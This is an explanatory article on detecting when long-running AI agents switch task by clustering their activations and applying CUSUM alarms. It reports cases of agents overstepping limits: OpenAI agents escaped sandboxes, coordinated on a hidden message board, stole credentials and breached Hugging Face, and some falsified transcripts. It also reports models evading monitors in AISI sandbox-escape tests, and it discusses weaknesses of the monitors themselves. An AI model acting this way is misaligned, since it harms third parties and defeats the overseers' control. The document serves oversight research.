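# Using shifts in activation clustering to detect when a long-running AI agent changes context

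## What is a context change in an agent, and why look for it inside the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a code editor or a command line, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or gives up. Each pass through the loop is called a step. A long job can run to thousands of steps over hours or days, and the work at the end may not resemble the work at the start. A context change is the point where the agent starts a different kind of task, whether or not anyone permitted it.

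One proposed way to detect such a change is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. A program groups the activations by similarity, without using labels (activation clustering), and raises an alarm when they move from one group to another or away from all of them. This approach draws on drift detection, a set of statistical methods for testing whether new data in a stream still resembles earlier data. Most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from related problems, and very little comes from agents that have been running for hours.

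### What the monitor would read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to several thousand entries in a large model, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the update that the layer computes, then

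$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The layer also uses the vectors of earlier tokens to compute the update, so an error message from forty steps ago can affect the word the model produces now. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are the vectors that a model computes inside its layers, and researchers often read them from the residual stream. The model computes them for every token, including those in tool results that it only reads, whether or not it writes out any reasoning. Only someone who runs the model can access them, so the developer or anyone hosting an open-weight model can do this kind of monitoring, but a customer who uses the model through an API normally can't.

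An overseer can monitor activations with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise one specific property. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) and built probes to detect it.

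To build a probe, someone has to think of the property beforehand and collect examples of it. An unsupervised monitor needs only a reference set of activations from work known to be normal, and it looks for any departure from that set. It could therefore in principle catch misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated. However, when it raises an alarm, the overseer learns only that the agent is doing something unfamiliar and has to find out what.

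Researchers often score both sorts of detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. For example, 100 steps in which an agent hunts for passwords and 100 in which it writes code make 10,000 possible pairs. If the password-hunting step gets the higher score in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the positive cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms when almost every step is innocent. It also doesn't measure detection delay, the number of steps between a change and the alarm.

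### Changed, permitted, harmful

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test, edits a function and runs the test again, but it still fails. The error message points to a database connection, so the agent changes the server's settings. The server rejects one of the changes because the agent lacks permission, and the agent starts searching the machine for passwords and access keys. It has gone from coding to system administration to acquiring credentials, and each step follows fairly sensibly from the one before.

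An overseer could ask of any step whether the kind of task has changed, whether the developer permitted what the agent is doing, and whether it does harm. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Changing the server's settings is a new kind of work, but the developer may well have allowed it. Deleting the failing test so that everything appears to pass is still coding, though hardly any developer would approve. The agent might find a password and never use it, which is out of bounds but does no damage. It might also cut off paying customers by restarting a server it had full permission to restart.

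Activation clustering gives direct evidence about only one of these matters, the kind of task. Permission depends on the agent's instructions and access rules, and harm depends on what happens afterwards. Overseers mostly care about unauthorised changes, which are context changes that fall outside what the agent was asked or allowed to do. A monitor that reports every context change would catch some of these, but it would also flag a great deal of legitimate work.

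### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented real case began inside OpenAI in 2026 and ended in the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it that August. The company had assigned its agents ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write a working exploit for vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were meant to work in sandboxes (isolated computers) without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model trained for persistence was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

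The earliest event in the report is also the closest to the coding example. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a spreadsheet to complete, and the task referred to online files that it could not reach. After a long stretch of reasoning it tried to compromise the internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed, but within one run the agent had gone from office work to attacking infrastructure. Over the following weeks the activity widened:

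| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 June–4 July | Gained administrator credentials for the package server, and eventually overloaded it | 27 June: an alert about network scanning; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
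| 5–7 July | Lost their access when OpenAI took the server offline | 5 July: a second alert; OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and took control of machines hosting their sandboxes | No alert in OpenAI's timeline |
| 10 July | Found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them | No alert in OpenAI's timeline |
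| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems and collected more credentials there | No alert in OpenAI's timeline |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual identity-related calls; staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The alert that led OpenAI to discover the incident came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so an alarm the next day would have come too late to stop most of the intrusion. A person reading along could not have kept up either, since Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging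 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the message board the longer it let them reason. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An overseer should probably most expect a context change when an agent is stuck on an impossible task with a large budget and no way to give up.

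Existing tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, which complicates the case for a new alarm. After the first alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings, and OpenAI conceded that the leaders handling the July response had not understood what the agents' communication meant. Another monitor that could only flag unusual behaviour might have changed little.

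OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agents' written reasoning, which mentions both the change of task and the lack of permission. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another, considering the attack on Hugging Face, wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion went ahead. Outside experts then disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who rejected it because the agent was doing what OpenAI had asked and cheating to get there. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the sense that the behaviour went far outside what OpenAI intended. Woodward was considering the goal, which had stayed much the same, while Hobbhahn was considering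 permission.

This case is hard for activation clustering, partly because hacking was the assigned task. An agent that goes from attacking the benchmark's software to attacking a company's servers is doing much the same kind of work on a different target, so its activations might barely change. The search for credentials and the coordination on the message board seem more likely to produce a visible shift, and the spreadsheet agent of 8 May seems more likely still. The activity was also spread over many separate runs. An agent that picked up a stolen credential from the board early in its run would have done little ordinary work beforehand, so a monitor that compared each agent only with its own past could have missed the change.

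None of this can be checked against the record. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations in OpenAI's report or in the independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR could not query the main model afterwards. The incident therefore shows what overseers would like to catch, and how quickly, but not whether activations would have helped. The same is true of a second case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test.

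### Why overseers want more than the transcript

The obvious alternative is a transcript monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had mostly been open in their reasoning about what they were doing, even about deceiving the graders. Such records may not be fully trustworthy. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, though OpenAI reported that no tampering it observed had reached the logs its monitors read. Still, the immediate lesson of the incident is to run the transcript monitor.

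A further signal could be useful because models may be getting harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks "monitorability", which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the conditions that oversight depends on might weaken. In a personal comment on that work, Taylor still judged current oversight "pretty decent", because overseers could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable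 had weakened, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

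Misbehaviour also became harder to detect from actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That share excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so it doesn't estimate how often a deployed agent would escape undetected. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says monitors typically review actions and reasoning text together, and both now look less dependable.

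OpenAI's researchers expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models improve, and their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names activations, alongside actions, as something a monitor could use. A model that solves a problem without writing the steps down still has to compute them, and that computation passes through its activations. But an overseer may not be able to interpret those activations, and a change of task may not stand out from everything else that varies between steps.

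The claim under test is that when an agent changes task, its activations move into a different group, or into a region new to the monitor, soon enough for an alarm to be useful. For the agent with the failing test, the monitor would have to raise the alarm while the agent is still searching for passwords, before it logs in with one.

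## How would an activation-clustering monitor work?

The monitor would work in two stages. Before the job starts, an overseer records the reference set and sorts its activations into clusters. While the agent works, a program turns each new step into a vector, finds the cluster it belongs to, if any, and updates a running score. Most of the design choices come in the first stage, and several of them determine which changes the monitor will miss.

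Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first stage in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, as it moved around a small grid with a key and a locked door, then clustered the activations sentence by sentence. They were studying how the model's reasoning leads to a move rather than building a monitor, but their settings give a concrete version of the procedure.

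"Activation clustering" is also the name of a method for finding poisoned training data, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018. The method clusters the activations of training examples that share a label, because examples planted by an attacker tend to form a separate cluster.

### Turning a step into a vector

The overseer first has to choose a layer. The last layer is a poor default because the model uses its output directly to predict the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers on a standard set of text tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, with good results about 60% of the way through the model.

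Very low layers have a different problem. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) looked for unusual words in the activations of three small language models. In the lower layers, mostly rare words stood out, so a monitor reading those layers might raise an alarm over an odd file name. The best layer was the 6th, 9th or 11th of 12, depending on the model, so an overseer would have to compare layers on the model being monitored. That comparison requires some labelled examples of context changes, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

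The next choice is how many tokens to combine into one vector. Single tokens are too noisy. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, found that activations move orders of magnitude further from one sentence to the next than from one token to the next, and that the token-level moves mostly reflect grammar. Okcu and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used only the vector for each sentence's last token, which also reflects the tokens before it.

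For an agent, the natural unit to monitor is the whole step, because that is what an overseer can block. But a step might contain 200 tokens of reasoning, a 50-token command and a 5,000-token log file. The log file would make up 95% of a plain average over those tokens, so the monitor would mostly track what the agent reads. Averaging the tokens the agent writes separately from those it reads avoids this, but gives the overseer two vectors per step to monitor. Averaging also dilutes short passages. If one sentence out of forty is about finding a password, it contributes a fortieth of the average. Using a vector for each sentence would preserve that information, but the monitor would have many more vectors to check, and each could cause a false alarm.

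Running totals don't suit long jobs. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) computed the features of each reasoning step from a total over all the steps so far, which is reasonable for a short chain. But at an agent's thousandth step, the new material would be roughly a thousandth of the total, so a late change would hardly register.

The vectors are still very long, so the overseer shortens them, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the reference set varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on, and keeps only the first few. Okcu and colleagues went from 2,880 numbers per sentence to 100 and kept 78% of the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 components and about half of the variance. Shortening the vectors helps partly because the distance measure for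 the novelty alarm needs an estimate of how every pair of numbers varies together. Going from 2,880 numbers to 100 reduces the values to estimate from more than four million to 5,050.

However, principal components preserve the directions in which normal work varies. If hunting for credentials differs from coding along a direction in which coding hardly varies, this step discards the difference. An overseer can partly compensate by also recording how much of each new vector the kept components fail to reproduce. A sudden rise would be suspicious. Harrasse and colleagues replaced principal components with a small network trained to place neighbouring sentences close together, and found that it recovered distinct phases of reasoning better. But a network trained only on normal work may still discard whatever makes abnormal work different.

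### Grouping the reference set

The simplest way to form the clusters is k-means. The overseer picks a number of clusters, $K$, and the program places $K$ centroids among the reference vectors. It assigns every vector to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{k(i)} \rVert^2$$

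where $x_i$ is a reference vector and $\mu_{k(i)}$ is the centroid of its cluster. The method is fast and leaves nothing out. It will also divide any data into $K$ groups, whether or not the data has groups in it.

HDBSCAN, the main alternative, estimates the density around each vector from the distance to its neighbours and links vectors in dense regions into clusters. It repeats this at different density thresholds and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. Vectors in sparse regions stay unassigned, which provides the "none" category without an extra step. The overseer has to set a minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters.

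That category is useful only if normal work mostly stays out of it. When Okcu and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, the clusters were better separated locally, but 77.1% of the sentences belonged to none of them. An alarm for unassigned sentences would therefore have gone off for most sentences of ordinary reasoning. They used k-means with 12 clusters instead, but these only weakly matched the kinds of reasoning found by a separate labelling. Whether clusters match an agent's tasks is a further question.

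There is no standard value of $K$. Yu and colleagues used five clusters, Carson and Reisizadeh used four, and Harrasse and colleagues chose the number using a statistical criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters. All three groups studied models answering questions or solving problems, and an agent that codes, browses and configures servers may well need more clusters. If $K$ is too small, testing and system administration end up in the same cluster, and the monitor can't detect a move between them. If $K$ is too large, each cluster holds so few reference steps that the monitor can only roughly estimate how often the agent normally visits it.

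### An alarm for one strange step

Once the clusters exist, the program can measure how far a new step lies from each of them. Straight-line distance is misleading because clusters are usually stretched, so monitors of this kind often use the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new vector, $\mu$ is the centroid, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how far the cluster spreads in each direction and how the directions vary together. The formula in effect measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 4 units in one direction and 1 unit in another. A vector 4 units from the centroid has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction, which is typical for the cluster, but a distance of 4 if it lies along the second.

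The program computes this distance to every cluster and assigns the step to the nearest one. If the nearest cluster is beyond a cutoff, the program labels the step "none" and raises the novelty alarm. The overseer can set the cutoff using normal steps that weren't used in the clustering, for example so that 2% of them fall outside it. The overseer can derive a cutoff from theory only if each cluster follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and Li and colleagues note that activations sometimes don't.

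They fitted one Gaussian to ordinary English sentences and found that about 1,000 sentences were enough. More elaborate versions, including a mixture of several Gaussians, brought no significant improvement. This is weak evidence that clustering, which adds similar complexity, may not help either. Their method detected wrong grammar and words that didn't fit together, but it didn't detect merely implausible sentences, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, at any intermediate layer. It might also miss an agent printing a configuration file that contains a password, because the command is ordinary and only the circumstances are wrong. They tested small models from before 2021, so current ones may differ.

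### An alarm for a changed mix of steps

A novelty alarm evaluates each step separately, so it would miss an agent that does nothing new but starts spending most of its time on something that used to be rare. To catch that, the monitor has to combine evidence from many steps. Statisticians call this kind of problem online change-point detection, in which data arrives one item at a time, its distribution may change at an unknown moment, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change with few false alarms before it.

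*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes a general framework for monitoring deployed language models. It treats a model's interactions as a sequence in which each one can depend on those before it, and summarises each with a score. The alarm follows a "stopping time", a rule that uses only what has happened so far. The score could be based on a step's activation cluster, but Xie would start from the observable record of prompts, responses and tool feedback. Xie would use internal representations "only as optional refinements", because they differ between models and overseers often cannot access them. The article reports no experiments, and it supports the alarm rule more than the choice of activations.

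The standard rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Let $k_t$ be the cluster of step $t$, $p(k)$ the share of steps in cluster $k$ during normal work, and $q(k)$ the share after the change. The monitor starts from $S_0 = 0$ and computes

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{q(k_t)}{p(k_t)}\right)$$

with an alarm as soon as $S_t \geq h$. A step that is more common after the change than before it raises the sum, and a step that is less common lowers it. The sum never goes below zero, and this matters a great deal in a long job. Without that floor, a thousand normal steps could leave the sum so far below zero that the monitor would need hundreds of changed steps to climb back.

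Take a coding agent whose steps fall into three clusters, which someone has looked through and named, plus "none" for steps that are far from all three:

| Cluster | Normal share $p$ | Changed share $q$ | Score $\ln(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Testing | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| Administration | 0.08 | 0.50 | +1.83 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.20 | +2.30 |

During normal work the average score is −0.80 per step, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change the average is +1.05. Suppose the first eight steps after the change are administration, editing, administration, none, administration, testing, administration and none. The sum goes 1.83, 0.73, 2.57, 4.87, 6.70, 5.60, 7.44, 9.74. With a threshold of $h = 9.21$, the alarm goes off on the eighth step. On average, the alarm takes about $9.21 / 1.05$, or 9 steps. The point where the sum last left zero can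 also be used to estimate when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes this standard technique for locating an attack inside a prompt.

The overseer sets the threshold according to how often they will accept a false alarm. While the agent works normally, the ratio $q/p$ averages exactly 1. If the monitor multiplies the ratios from any given step onwards, the product therefore also averages 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. The product reaches 10,000 when the sum of the logarithms reaches 9.21. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves the general result that the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ steps, which here is about 10,000.

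Making false alarms rarer adds surprisingly little delay. To reduce them to one per million steps, the overseer raises $h$ to 13.8, which increases the average delay from 9 steps to about 13. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is about the logarithm of the time between them, divided by the average score after the change. CUSUM achieves this delay, so no other rule would do much better with the same four categories.

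By comparison, an alarm on every "none" step would go off within about 5 steps of the change on average, but it would also go off every 50 steps during normal work. A novelty alarm is for a step so strange that the overseer wants to see it immediately, while CUSUM is for changes that can't be detected from any single step. For the agent with the failing test, even 9 steps could be too slow, since the agent may need only a few commands to find a password and log in.

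### What the example takes for granted

The guarantee of 10,000 steps depends on each step being independent of the one before, but an agent's steps are not independent, because it tends to do similar work for several steps in a row. Harrasse and colleagues found that when a model reasons, the next sentence stays in the same internal state about 70% to 82% of the time. They studied maths and general-knowledge problems, but an agent's internal state probably persists from one step to the next in a similar way.

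This could make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose administration still makes up 8% of normal steps, but each administration step has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Stretches of administration then last five steps on average, and one begins about every 62 steps. About a third of them last at least six steps, which is enough to trigger the alarm. The mean time between false alarms falls from at least 10,000 steps to about 190, even though the overall proportions haven't changed.

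Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which compares how likely each observation is before and after a change, given the earlier observations. For clusters, transition probabilities replace the shares. Yu and colleagues estimated these probabilities by counting how often one cluster follows another. If administration follows administration 80% of the time in normal work and 90% of the time after the change, each further administration step adds only 0.12 to the sum instead of 1.83. That would remove most of the false alarms but make the monitor much slower to detect a change, because a long stretch of administration is weaker evidence than the simple version assumes.

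The example also assumes that the clusters stay fixed. Activations from one set of weights aren't comparable with those from another, so the overseer has to record and cluster a new reference set after each model update. Even with the same model, a new programming language or a different tool might move the vectors for ordinary editing out of the editing cluster.

Real signals may also be much weaker than the one in the table. Okcu and colleagues found that one cluster appeared in 14.0% of the sentences where the model settled on its move, compared with 5.9% of similarly placed sentences. If a difference of that size lasted and the monitor used only this cluster, the average score would be about +0.04, and the monitor would need roughly 200 sentences to reach the same threshold. This is a pessimistic case, because settling on a move is far subtler than switching from coding to administration.

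Detection can be much slower in practice than in theory. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up, based on 33 measurements per token from the text and the model's output probabilities. In theory, the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed Gaussian measurements took about 41 tokens. A trained network took 11 to 13 but caught fewer than a third of the cases. Itkin attributed most of the gap between theory and practice to the score, which kept only a fraction of the information in the measurements. Replacing a vector of thousands of numbers with one of four cluster names discards far more information. Itkin's measurements were not activations, and a hallucination lasting 11 tokens is much shorter than a change of task, but a delay calculated from a table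 like the one above is probably a best case.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

The largest assumption is that the overseer knows $q$, the mix of steps after the change. For a change nobody anticipated, the overseer can only guess $q$, and the guess may be wrong. If the agent spends only half its time on the new work, the average score drops from +1.05 to +0.13 and the alarm comes much later. If the new activity looks like testing, every step scores −1.10 and the alarm never comes.

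The overseer could instead ignore which known cluster the agent moves to and assume only that the share of "none" steps will rise, say from 2% to 20%. Each "none" step then scores +2.30 and every other step −0.20. With the same threshold, the delay is about 30 steps instead of 9, but the monitor will respond to any unfamiliar activity. It will miss familiar activity that happens at the wrong time.

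Another option is to estimate $q$ from the data. In the generalised likelihood ratio version of CUSUM, the program considers every possible starting point for the change and uses the $q$ that best fits the steps since then. With clusters, that $q$ is the proportion of steps in each cluster since that point. This method detects a shift in any direction, including harmless ones. For example, normal work is only 60% editing, so nineteen editing steps in a row would pass the threshold of 9.21, though any coding agent might do that. To avoid such false alarms, the overseer would have to raise the threshold and accept slower detection. Xie and colleagues add that the program generally can't update this statistic with a single addition at each step, so in practice it considers only a recent window.

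Statisticians have several compromises between these. A mixture version averages over many candidate values of $q$, giving more weight to those the overseer finds plausible. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes an adaptive CUSUM by Lorden and Pollak. It scores each step using an estimate of $q$ from the steps before it, and takes less computation than the generalised version. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes a more cautious approach in which the overseer specifies a family of possible changes and designs the alarm for the least favourable one.

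For an agent, the overseer should probably run several CUSUMs at once. One could detect a rise in administration, another a rise in "none", and a third whatever change the overseer fears most on that job. Each extra CUSUM adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise a little. The overseer also has to write down a $q$ for each feared change, which requires some of the foresight that a probe would have needed.

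### A fixed or an updating reference set

The remaining choice is whether to keep the reference set fixed throughout the job. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift as any statistical dependence between the data and the time it arrives. Nearly every agent run drifts by that definition, because an agent typically reads files, then edits them, then runs the tests. A fixed reference set therefore needs examples of all these phases, or the monitor will raise an alarm each time the agent starts a new one.

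Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two approaches on a simulated group of agents that kept learning new answers from one another. They monitored the text of the agents' answers, not activations. With fixed limits, the monitor raised repeated alarms as the group learned. With limits based on the most recent 200 rounds, it raised few alarms and still caught an agent that turned hostile within 10 rounds. However, it could miss an agent that turned hostile slowly enough, because the limits moved along with the agent.

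An updating set has practical problems too. If "none" normally makes up 2% of steps, a window of 200 steps will contain about four of them, but often two or six by chance. If administration doesn't appear in the window, its estimated normal share is zero and the first administration step gets an infinite score, so the program has to give every cluster some minimum share. Hinder and colleagues also describe recurring drift, where an old distribution comes back. If an agent returned to editing after 300 steps of server work, a monitor whose window covers only the last 200 steps would score the editing as abnormal.

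A fixed set taken from many earlier jobs avoids these problems and doesn't depend on the current agent having started out normally. When a legitimate kind of work keeps setting off the alarm, a person can check those steps and add them to the set. This takes human time, but it prevents the agent from changing its own baseline just by continuing to work.

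## Do a model's activations group by the task it is doing?

The alarms can only work if coding steps produce activations close to those of other coding steps and separate from those of administration steps. There is good reason to expect this, because a language model learns by predicting the next token in many kinds of document. The likely next token differs between a recipe, a court judgment and a server log, so a model makes better predictions if it represents the kind of document it is processing.

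In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They argued that training on long, coherent documents forces a model to infer a hidden concept that runs through each document. When the model later sees several examples of one task, it likewise infers the concept they share.

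Later work found traces of this inference in activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a model often compresses the examples into a single "task vector", which then determines how it handles the next input. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Todd, Li and colleagues, found that a small number of a model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) carry a similar vector. Inserting this vector into text that looked nothing like the original examples still made the model perform the task, and the effect was strong in the middle layers. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that as a prompt includes more examples, the vectors for one task draw closer together and the vectors for different tasks move apart, which makes the tasks easier to separate by clustering.

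These tasks are tiny, though. A prompt might list a few pairs of words and end with "big →", and the researchers read the activations at that final arrow. An agent's run has no equivalent position, and the task is only one of many things that affect its activations. K-means groups vectors by whatever varies most, which could be the task, the topic, the programming language or the part of speech.

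### Clusters of single tokens mostly follow vocabulary

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports the most detailed test. They recorded activations from a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B while it solved maths problems, and clustered the vectors token by token. They also clustered the principal components of those vectors and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each vector using a few features from a large set. People can often name these features. With all three methods, the assigned group kept changing at seemingly arbitrary tokens. In one solution, the model stayed in the same group for only 2.2 to 2.6 tokens on average, and the groups mostly reflected vocabulary and other properties of individual tokens.

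Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, gave a similar result on exam questions. Raw activations, principal components and sparse autoencoder features all clustered by part of speech, with the exam subjects mixed together. A noun from a biology question lay nearer to a noun from a law question than to a verb from its own sentence.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's alternative, Representational Effective Theory (RET), learns a new representation before any clustering. A small network called the encoder, $f$, reads the activations up to token $t$, written $x_t$, and compresses them into a vector of 128 numbers, $z_t = f(x_t)$. A second network, $T$, predicts the next of these vectors from the current one. Training reduces the error

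$$\lVert T(z_t) - \bar{f}(x_{t+1}) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar{f}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The slow copy helps to stop the encoder from making prediction trivially easy by giving every token the same vector. This training favours information that changes slowly. The next word is hard to predict from 128 numbers, but if the model is in the middle of some algebra, it will probably still be doing algebra one token later.

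They then sorted the RET vectors into 64 clusters with k-means and merged neighbouring clusters into 12 groups, which GPT-5.4 named from sample passages. The groups included restating the problem, manipulating symbols, checking candidate answers and writing out the final solution. In one solution, the model interrupted a long stretch of algebra three times to question its own work. The group changed each time, then changed back when the algebra resumed.

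In one solution, RET's groups lasted 7.3 tokens on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for the others. Even 7.3 tokens is only a few words, so the phases are clear only over longer stretches. To compare the methods, Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the most common group in each 50-token window. One language model described the course of the reasoning from these groups alone, another described it from the text, and five more rated from 1 to 10 how well the two descriptions agreed. Over 100 solutions, RET averaged 5.74, compared with 4.86 for a temporal sparse autoencoder, a variant trained so that some of its features change slowly, and 3.52 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

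On that scale, 4 means weak overlap and 6 means moderate overlap, so even RET's groups gave a rough account. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't report a score for clusters of raw activations or principal components. They judged those by looking at a few solutions with each token coloured by group, which they considered their main evidence. They also found that a predictor could explain 91% of the variation in the next RET vector from the current one, compared with at most 72% for the alternatives. But RET is trained to be predictable in this way, so that result is less informative.

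Stronger evidence comes from steering, or changing the activations while the model runs. When GPT-OSS-20B had to add the numbers from 1 to 11, it normally added them one at a time. Pushing its activations towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval" made it use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. Pushing them towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity made the model resolve ambiguity in 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with sparse autoencoder features. These clusters seem to capture something that affects what the model does next, not just a pattern in its wording.

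An overseer could feasibly train RET for each new model. Recording the activations took roughly 20 to 30 GPU-hours, and training took one or two hours on one or two GPUs. For an agent, the overseer would have to record activations from agent runs, which are longer and more varied than maths solutions.

### Planted changes of scene

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested whether representations change when the context does. They gave Pythia-160M short texts that jump between unrelated scenes, such as a goal in a soccer match, a rainstorm and a library. They measured how similar the representations were within a scene and how sharply the similarity dropped at each boundary. In the table, a higher score means a sharper contrast between scenes. The second column of scores was computed by averaging the raw activations of four neighbouring tokens.

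| Planted scenes | Sparse autoencoder | Four-token average | Temporal sparse autoencoder | RET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer goal, rainstorm, library | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Baking, fire alarm, fire truck | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Hiking, hidden cave, treasure | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Across the six texts in the test, RET averaged 0.643 and the temporal sparse autoencoder averaged 0.107. RET also placed each "and" near the other words from its scene, while the other representations tended to group every "and" together.

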